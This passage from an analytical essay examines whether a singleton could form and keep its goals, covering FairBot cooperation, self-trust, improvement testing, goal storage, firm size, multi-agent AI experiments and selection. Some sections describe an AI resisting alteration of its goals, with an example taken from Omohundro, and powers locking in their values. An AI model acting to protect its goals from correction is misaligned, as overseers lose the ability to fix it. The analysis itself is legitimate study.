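2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate. In symbols, □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. This has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, so "*A* and *B*" is provable.
4. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

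The parent in the earlier example needed the step from "provable" to "true" for facts about comets and fuel, which don't depend on what anyone proves. With FairBots, the step holds automatically because the programs act on the proofs they find.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if its proof system is reliable. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, including some that contradict each other. A refinement, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that would cooperate with any program.

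Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited time and memory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of it to two copies of a program that looks only at proofs up to a certain length, and shows that they cooperate whenever the limit is high enough. A survey, *Math for AI safety* (2026), reports that researchers have checked such proofs by computer, and that some people prefer programs that simulate each other because they find this more robust. If such a program cooperates without running a simulation on, say, 5% of occasions, a chain of simulations stops after about twenty levels on average instead of continuing forever.

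For a singleton, this would help more with faction than with changing goals, since FairBots can cooperate even when their goals are entirely different. The method also requires code that people can prove things about, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. Each part must also be sure that the code it reads is the code the other part is running, which is hard if the code took ten years to arrive.

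### Trust without proof

A mathematician can be very confident in arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent, and an agent might likewise trust its future self without proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines trusting another agent as not wanting to modify it when given the chance, and examines when an agent trusts its later self in this sense.

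Their results concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything about its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation at once. It then has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and is worth the same. But this agent makes all its decisions at the start, so it has no later choices to trust or distrust.

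A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, and this can go wrong even if its goal never changes. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *p*, pressing green is worth 10*p* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *p*), so it will press red whenever *p* is below a third. Like the two workshops stuck at quality 0, the agent and its other self can share a goal and still settle on the worse outcome.

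An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite how it makes decisions. It would be modifying itself, but its values would not drift, because it would still want the money. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if it faces no such traps and meets several other conditions. These include that each modification can change only one later response, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player who knows the exact value of her next move before finding it.

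They call these results sketches, and think a realistic theory would have to cover agents that haven't had time to work out all the consequences of their beliefs. They also expect some limits to remain. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

### No perfect test for improvements

An agent that can't foresee everything its successor will do could test it. But Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test can always finish, approve every change that makes a program better and reject all others. Suppose such a test existed, and the current program answers 0 to a question whose correct answer is 1. A proposed replacement could run the test on itself, then answer 0 if the test approves it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test would then either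 approve a program that is no better or reject an improvement. Adding randomness to the test doesn't help.

But an agent can avoid one of these errors by accepting the other. A test that rejects every change never approves a bad one. A more useful test approves only changes that come with a proof, so it rejects many good changes that lack one. The theorem therefore limits how much a cautious agent can improve, but it doesn't limit how long the agent can keep its goals.

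In practice, engineers test a program for a limited time on a limited number of cases. Moser and colleagues show that such tests can reliably find changes that improve the score on those cases. But they also construct a series of changes in which the score rises every time while the program's true quality falls. For example, if every trial lasts a year, each new version might do slightly more good in its first year and much more harm afterwards.

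Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI making a billion successive changes to itself is bound to go wrong if it doesn't prove them correct, because each change carries a separate risk of failure. If the risk is one in a billion per change, the AI has about a 37% chance of getting through all of them. For a 99% chance, the risk would have to be one in a hundred billion.

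Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, doubts that anyone could prove such things about the messy learning systems that seem most likely to become very intelligent. He suspects that the easier it is to prove things about a system, the less freely it can learn. But a singleton could stop after a thousand changes rather than a billion, once it was clever enough for its purposes, or keep its earlier versions running so that they could undo a mistake.

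### Storing a goal for a billion years

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it feasible to preserve detailed descriptions of a wide variety of values perfectly. It also argues that institutions run by such AI could, with high probability, pursue those values competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions lose their purposes partly because their members die and their successors want other things. Digital minds need not die, and an institution can copy them exactly.

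Part of the argument rests on error correction. Suppose that an institution keeps several copies of a record and goes by the majority, and that each copy is wrong about a given item with probability *p*. Three copies give the wrong answer if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million.

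In ordinary computer memory, the chance that a given bit flips on a given day is very roughly 1.5 in 100 billion. If an institution keeps three copies of a one-gigabyte description of its goals, and compares and repairs them daily, it can expect about two wrong bits in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in that time is about one in ten billion. Without the repairs, errors would build up until most of the copies were wrong.

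This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If one design flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of corrupting all of them together, the risk is at least 1 in 100,000 no matter how many copies there are. Different hardware in different places would help, but a bug in the repair software could still affect every copy.

Error correction also protects only the text. Someone with a perfect copy of the word "liberty" could still not know how to apply it to a mind that can be in two places at once. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, and understood that file equally well however much it learned, protecting the file would almost be enough. But in animals and in today's neural networks, goals and knowledge seem to be mixed together, so an institution might have to preserve whole minds. The unalterable nodes of the 2010 discussion could keep a text perfectly but couldn't learn.

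### Asking the founders

Finnveden and colleagues therefore also consider preserving minds that understand the goals. An institution could store emulations of its founders, or AI systems that know what the founders meant, run them when a difficult question came up, and reset them afterwards.

This would settle much of what de Blanc's method leaves open. For example, an agent whose goal was the second cell from the left could ask its designer whether the left end or the door mattered. Value drift is a change that an agent's earlier self would not have endorsed, so an agent that can consult its earlier self can find out whether a proposed reading of its goal would count as drift.

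But the founders have to understand the question. If that takes ten years of study, they will no longer be quite the minds that the institution preserved, and whoever designs the course can influence their answer. One precaution would be to wake several copies of each founder and give them different teachers. If the copies all reach the same answer, it probably reflects the founders' values more than the teaching. If they disagree, the original goal may not settle the question.

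In that case, the singleton could, without clearly betraying its founders, choose any answer that some of the copies endorsed. Its parts would still all have to choose the same answer, and until they agreed, each would have to stick to actions that were good under every answer.

Majority voting doesn't protect against mistakes that the founders share, either. If the founders are a thousand copies of someone who never thought about animals, all of them will overlook animals.

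### A golf ball in a hole

Tomasik isn't sure whether a civilisation will ever manage to preserve its goals, but leans towards thinking it is hard. He says it might try because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal. In an example he takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because the result would be terrible by its present standards.

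Tomasik also compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it drops into a hole, where it stays until something knocks it out. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of fixing its values and, once they are fixed, a 1 in a million chance per century of something dislodging them. In the long run, its values will be fixed 99.9% of the time, for an average of 100 million years at a stretch. But each time its values are dislodged, the civilisation may go on to fix different ones, whereas a strong singleton would have to keep the first set.

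On the other side, Tomasik thinks advanced AI may turn out to be a society of interacting parts with no overall goal that anyone could write down and protect. Software goals are also much easier to edit than goals in brains, so without a strong effort to preserve them, they might change faster than ours. Competing AIs may have to improve themselves too quickly to check what they are doing. Tomasik cites Hanson's view that even AIs with carefully protected values would drift, because competition would change which of them had influence. This last problem should affect a singleton least, provided it prevents competition among its own parts.

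*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly intelligent agent wouldn't want a single fixed goal. Evolution gave animals many separate drives instead of one utility function, and the paper argues that this variety keeps an intelligence balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world. However, an agent can have many values without changing them. For forty years, a parent can want her children to be healthy, kind and happy, and only change how much weight she gives each as circumstances change. If adaptability requires the values to change, a singleton would have to give up some adaptability to keep its values.

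Tomasik expects that even if a future civilisation fixes its values for good, they will have changed a great deal before then, perhaps so much that we would find them almost completely alien. He would be surprised if, of everything that has lived on Earth over billions of years, the people of the twenty-first century were the ones whose values lasted. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is more hopeful about our influence, and disputes the common view that the effects of present actions fade over long periods. But a singleton could be strong without keeping any values that we would recognise, as long as it kept its own.

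## Does better communication favour one agent or many?

A singleton that could keep its goals for billions of years would first have to form in a world full of other powers. Bostrom thinks the historical trend toward larger political units would produce one if it continued. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and lately to regional alliances and global institutions.

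He expects several technologies to help, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI. A catastrophe might help too, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Cryptography could hinder a singleton that depends on strong central control, because it lets people hide their dealings from the centre. But it might make a looser singleton easier to run, because unforgeable signatures, as in the generals' problem, let distant parts check that an order is genuine.

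### Where the trend has gone lately

The number of independent political units has clearly fallen over the past three thousand years. In 1978, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 of them in 1000 BC and fewer than 200 in his own day. By extending this trend, he projected a world state in about 2300.

Since then the curve has stopped falling, and the largest states now hold smaller shares of the world's people and land. Around 1820, more than a third of humanity lived in China, while India, now the most populous country, has less than a fifth. The British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land in 1920, while Russia, the largest country today, covers about a ninth. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. The colonial empires broke up just as telephones, radio and satellites were spreading, and the independence movements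 had radios too, so better communication is evidently not enough to hold a state together.

Bostrom could reply that his trend is about higher levels of organisation, and that nearly all the new states joined global institutions. But those institutions can't do what a singleton has to do. For example, the UN Security Council can't settle a conflict between its five permanent members, because any of them can veto its decisions.

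The last merger also lacks a motive behind many earlier ones. City-states and small kingdoms often united because they feared a common enemy. If only two powers remain, they have no third power to fear, though one may still conquer the other.

### Why isn't there one big firm?

Economists have studied a smaller version of this question. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets coordinate people so well, and why one company doesn't run everything if companies coordinate them better.

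His answer to the first puzzle is that markets cost something to use. A buyer must find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. Under a single employment contract, a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details from day to day. But as a firm grows, its managers find each extra task harder to organise and make more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until organising one more task costs as much as buying it from somebody else.

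Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they reduce the cost of managing people at a distance. He added in a footnote that they also reduce the cost of using the market, and that firms will shrink if that cost falls more than the cost of managing.

To see how this works, suppose that a firm's *n*th task costs it *n* pounds to organise, and that buying any task from outside costs £100:

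| What the telephone does | Cost of the *n*th task inside | Cost outside | Tasks the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *n* | 100 | 100 |
| Halves both costs | *n*/2 | 50 | 100 |
| Halves only the cost outside | *n* | 50 | 50 |
| Halves only the cost inside | *n*/2 | 100 | 200 |

In *Shrinking Hierarchy*, David Friedman expects something like the outcome in the third row. He infers from Coase that anything making outside deals cheaper reduces the best size for a firm, in the extreme case to one person. That inference is right only if the cost of managing people stays the same.

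In practice, firms have grown a little. Those with at least 500 employees had about 45% of American private-sector workers in 1988 and about 54% in 2021. Yet about six million American firms have employees, and Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has roughly one in 1,700 of the world's workers. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* points out that if size had no disadvantages, industries would keep concentrating until one firm was left. Nothing close to that has happened, although antitrust law is part of the reason.

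### Minds that trade

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied Coase's reasoning to minds in a blog post of July 2026. A human mind has to do a great deal for itself because it can exchange knowledge with other minds only through language, which he compares to a country's single trading port. AIs that could send one another skills and memories directly would have thousands of ports. An AI that knew no chemistry could borrow the knowledge when it needed it, much as a company hires a lawyer. Easy communication would then produce many narrow specialists, few of which could manage alone.

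But the same links would also make a very large mind easier to run. Like Coase in his footnote, Millidge concludes that the effect on size depends on whether better links ease coordination more within one mind or between separate minds.

He suspects that the two outcomes would differ little in the extreme case. A liver cell relies on other cells for almost everything that a free-living cell does for itself. A biologist could describe it as a trader in an enormous economy of cells or as part of a single animal. If trade between minds became easy enough, an economy of specialists might gradually come to act like one mind without any of them conquering the others.

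That might produce a singleton, but not a strong one, because traders who make a deal still have their own goals, as David and John did. Liver cells serve the body mainly because they share its genes, and good terms of trade would be a poor substitute for shared genes. Millidge himself counts differences in values among the things that separate agents, and more bandwidth doesn't remove those differences.

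He also points out that communication isn't the main difficulty in hiring an outsider. The client has to explain the background, find somebody who cares about the work, and check the result. Receiving research sooner doesn't make a client better able to judge it.

### What reaches the bottom

Coase said that management gets harder as firms grow, but didn't explain why in much detail. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson proposed that each level of a hierarchy carries out only part of what the level above intended, and that these losses multiply. If there are seven levels below the director, and each achieves 90% of what the one above it wanted, then 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the director's intention reaches the bottom. If each level achieves 99%, then 93% reaches the bottom.

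Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one chain, each person redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl, and by the eighteenth redrawing it was recognisably a cat, though nobody had meant to change it. Williamson stressed that a director would lose some control even if every subordinate shared the director's goals exactly, so the problem applies to copies of one agent with the same goal as well as to ambitious governors.

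This can limit a firm's size quite sharply. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, a worker who did precisely what the director wanted would earn the firm £100, and each worker costs £50, including a share of the managers' pay. At 90% per level, a firm with six levels below the director has a million workers, who each earn it about £53, and it makes a profit of about £3 million. With a seventh level, it has ten million workers, who each earn it about £48, and it loses more than £20 million. At 99% per level, the firm could profitably grow to 68 levels and 10⁶⁸ workers, far more than the number of atoms in the Sun.

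A small improvement at each step can therefore make the limit irrelevant. A singleton with a trillion parts, in groups of ten, would need twelve levels below the top. If each level preserved 90% of what the singleton intended, 72% would be lost by the bottom level. If each preserved 99.9%, the loss would be only about 1%.

More bandwidth alone won't raise fidelity to 99.9%, because the receiver still has to interpret an order or a goal even when it is copied perfectly. However, the simple formula assumes that anything lost at one level is never recovered. A director who inspects the work at the bottom can notice that an order was misunderstood and correct it.

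*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), claims that every organisation eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. A manager with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and asks worse questions the next time. In eight of the ten simulations shown, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two it collapsed when the simulation ran longer.

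But no such collapse occurred when they assumed that the answers got worse in proportion to the questions. It appeared only when they made the answers get worse faster, by raising the quality of the questions to the power 1.2. They cite Bartlett's work and similar experiments in support of this change, and admit that their model doesn't prove anything.

### One AI system or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured such drawbacks on a small scale by giving the same tasks to a single AI agent and to four kinds of team whose agents communicate. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on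 the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally lowered performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Errors also spread much further when the agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work. The formula fitted to these results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of new cases.

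A team usually does more computing than a single agent, and many comparisons ignore this. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) allowed both the same amount of written reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did at least as well as the teams. Their explanation is that messages between agents can lose information about the question but can't add any. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team can do more computing.

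Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate than systems that did not communicate but had a comparable budget or could answer several times. In one of the studies, five agents that debated the question were right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single answer (67.0%) but worse than a majority vote among five answers without debate (74.7%).

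Debate can lower accuracy because agents talk one another out of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with the wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. After one round, a group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Accuracy rises only if it starts below 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. This may partly explain why working in teams helps weak agents more than strong ones.

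Agents' messages can contain new evidence only if the agents have seen different things, as in the coin game. The agents also have to use that evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among debating models, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to reconcile the results for and against teams. In its simplified model, a single agent becomes less reliable as it has to attend to more material at once, and a team loses something whenever one agent hands work to another. If attending to more material didn't make an agent less reliable, one agent would always do at least as well as a team. Otherwise, the better choice depends on the sizes of the two losses, which is close to Coase's comparison between the costs inside and outside a firm.

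These experiments show very little about civilisations. The agents worked on short tasks towards a goal the researchers had given them, and none owned anything or could take over the others. A team that obeys a coordinator is also more like a small singleton than a world of independent powers, so its success at financial analysis is no evidence that independence is useful. The 45% limit describes particular models and tasks, not agents in general.

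### Knowledge that is hard to send

The classic argument for leaving decisions to many people is in Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to leave half empty. A central planner can't collect all of it in time, so the people who have it should make the decisions. Prices then coordinate those decisions. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

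Better communication and computing weaken this argument, at least for knowledge that people can write down. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can record what used to be local know-how and help head offices use it. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. It finds that the early evidence mostly fits these predictions, though some conditions could still favour decentralisation. But Hayek thought that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics". A foreman may know from its sound that a machine is about to jam without being able to describe the sound.

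Even if some knowledge can't be communicated, Hayek's argument is about who should decide, not what they should want. A foreman who cared only about the company's success would use his knowledge at least as well as one who also wanted a bonus. Likewise, copies of an agent that share one goal would use their knowledge at least as well as agents with separate goals, and they could even set prices for one another.

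### Ideas that look bad

When there are many agents with different opinions, somebody is also more likely to try an idea that most people think is stupid. Suppose a good idea looks bad to 95% of investors. If the inventor can approach 100 investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If all the money belongs to one investor, the chance is 5%.

Agents that are all alike may also fail together. Until the 1950s, most internationally traded bananas were of one variety, the Gros Michel. The plants were clones, so a fungus that could kill one could kill them all. The fungus ruined so many plantations that growers had to switch to another variety, whose plants are also clones.

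AI systems have a similar problem. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out, so adding more of them doesn't make the errors cancel out. If *n* agents each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the average of their estimates is only as good as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

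independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million agents are worth slightly less than ten independent ones. A singleton with a trillion identical parts might therefore have less variety of judgement than a small committee of strangers.

In another post, Millidge replies that a singleton could produce this variety inside itself. His example is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the computer game StarCraft II. Its designers created a league of many players with different strategies, which improved by competing with one another. All the players belonged to one training process with a single overall aim.

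Large companies find it hard to do the same with start-ups, and Millidge thinks this is largely because of conflicting interests. The founders want shares that the company doesn't want to give them, and a successful new product may take customers from the old ones. A singleton's parts would not have these conflicts if they shared one goal. A singleton could also keep track of what it had already tried, while separate inventors often repeat one another's failures.

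The singleton would find it difficult to maintain this variety, because it would have to keep funding projects that it believed were a waste of money for long enough to find out whether it was wrong. It might set up 100 internal investors with different opinions and give each a budget, which would restore the 99.4% chance in the example. But if a central committee reviewed their choices and cancelled the ones that looked foolish, the chance would fall back towards 5%.

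Millidge suggests that a singleton would also need several independent judges of its experiments, since a single judge can make the same mistake every time. He wonders whether a singleton with so much independence inside it would start to look like a decentralised system again. That seems to depend on what varies, since parts that hold different beliefs but share a goal can still make up a strong singleton. But Millidge also wants the singleton to explore different values, and asks whether this might make it fall apart. He leans towards thinking that a singleton could explore better than independent agents, but says he has no definite conclusion.

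### Must the cleverest agent win?

In September 2026, Millidge considered what strong competition would do to a population of different minds. Suppose that each kind of mind has a score *S*, and that selection makes its share of the population proportional to *e*^(β*S*), where β is the strength of selection. If one kind scores 0.1 more than another, it is 2.7 times as common when β is 10, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 100. As β grows without limit, only the kind with the best score survives, or several kinds if they tie.

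This assumes that the scores stay fixed, but in nature they often depend on what others are doing. Some fish in Lake Tanganyika eat the scales of other fish. Their mouths bend either left or right, which determines the side they attack from. When one kind becomes common, its victims learn to watch that side, so the rarer kind eats better and neither can take over. Stronger selection doesn't help the more common kind and may hold the two closer to their balance.

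This variety disappears if one quality is an advantage in every situation. Millidge asks whether intelligence is such a quality. A more intelligent agent may be able to do everything a less intelligent one can and more, so it could copy any successful strategy and improve on it. For example, people can't outswim dolphins, but they can build submarines.

He sees several ways this could fail. Extra intelligence might take more resources than it is worth. A general mind might never quite match a specialist. Some strategies also depend on what an agent already has. A newcomer may understand perfectly how the owner of the only harbour makes money, but he can't do the same without a harbour. Weaker agents can also form a coalition against one that is about to win, as the other European powers did against Napoleon.

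Millidge used to expect specialised AI to become more important, but now says the success of large general systems has refuted him fairly convincingly. He thinks little would prevent a singleton if the trend continues. But even if more intelligent agents always win, ten equally intelligent ones could survive together, each with its own goals, because none would have an advantage over the rest. A singleton would emerge only if one of them pulled ahead and stayed ahead, or if they merged.

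Whether separate agents would gain by merging depends on what Millidge calls the "internalization gap", meaning the benefits of separate minds that one mind can't reproduce within itself. If there is no gap, a singleton could fill every niche with its own specialists. If the gap is large, many agents might outperform a singleton, although one already in charge could prevent them from using their advantage.

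### A door that opens one way

A world of many powers could become a singleton even after thousands of years, and the singleton could then prevent a return to many powers. Millidge therefore compares a singleton to an absorbing state in mathematics, which a process can enter but not leave. If the comparison holds, the probability that a singleton has formed can only rise over time.

The chance that a singleton ever forms need not approach 100%. If the chance is 1% in every century, the total reaches 63% after 10,000 years and more than 99% after 50,000. But if it is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never reaches 2%. The chance per century might fall like this if colonies spread too far apart to conquer one another, or if the powers became better at blocking anyone who tried to take over.

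Other outcomes may be irreversible too. Civilisation could die out, or scatter beyond the reach of any one agent. If each century carries a 1% chance of a singleton and a 3% chance of one of these other outcomes, a singleton will eventually form in only a quarter of cases.

The comparison also assumes that singletons don't break up, which many critics of the idea dispute. But the world could spend most of its time under singletons even if none were permanent. If a singleton had a 1% chance per century of forming when there was none, and a 0.1% chance per century of breaking up once formed, the world would spend about 91% of the very long run under one singleton or another.
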